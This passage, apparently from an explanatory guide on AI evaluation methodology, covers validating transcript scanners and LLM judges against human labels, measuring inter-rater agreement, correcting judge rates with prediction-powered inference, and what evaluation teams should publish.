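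Much of the guide concerns "scanners", programs or language models that search transcripts for a behaviour such as refusal. To validate a scanner, evaluators run it, select transcripts from every category of result, have people label them without seeing the scanner's output, and compare the labels with that output. One careful person is enough to label a fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Judgements such as harmfulness need several people, and evaluators should report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. They can combine the ratings by majority vote or by the Delphi method, in which people see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Dubois and colleagues also advise studying the disagreements for signs of an ambiguous category. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a short summary of the guide, says only that subjective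 questions "may need" several annotators.

In July 2026, nine countries, including the UK and the US, and the European Union jointly published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* through the wider International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The paper tells evaluators to check LLM judges and scanners against human labels on a representative sample. It also tells them to adjust their prompts and settings on different data from those they report, and calls failure to do so one of the most consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

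The network's document mainly covers automated tests of capability. It leaves tests of agents, and of how likely a model is to misbehave, to other guidance. It suggests comparing several LLM judges, but not measuring agreement between the people who check those judges. This is a serious gap, because a judge's score against human labels means little if another person would have labeled the transcripts differently. A representative sample may also contain very few unsafe transcripts, so a team would need to add likely unsafe ones and weight them.

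The document also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct an LLM judge's rate. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all transcripts + (human rate − judge's rate on the checked sample)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of all 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 400, it flags 9% and human raters flag 6%. The corrected rate is 8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%. But any difference in the human rate changes the corrected rate by the same amount. If the human rate is 3% when both raters must flag a transcript and 9% when one flag is enough, the corrected rate is 2% under the first rule and 8% under the second.

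In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US centre CAISI invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft guidance for automated benchmarks, and said it expected to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

### What to publish

A reader could check most of a team's conclusions about agreement from the following:

- The question, the unit and the full rubric, including any changes after the pilot.
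- How the team chose the transcripts, the weights it used and how many transcripts shared each prompt.
- Who the raters were, how the team trained them and what it hid from them.
- The number of transcripts that both raters flagged, that each flagged alone and that neither flagged, before any discussion.
- Kappa and positive and negative agreement for every round, with intervals clustered by prompt.
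- The rule for combining votes, and the unsafe rate under both that rule and the alternatives.
- The number of verdicts that changed during adjudication, and every transcript the team excluded.
- The individual votes, and the input, rubric and decision of any LLM judge, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping in the log.

When a transcript contains details that could help an attacker, STREAM lets developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.
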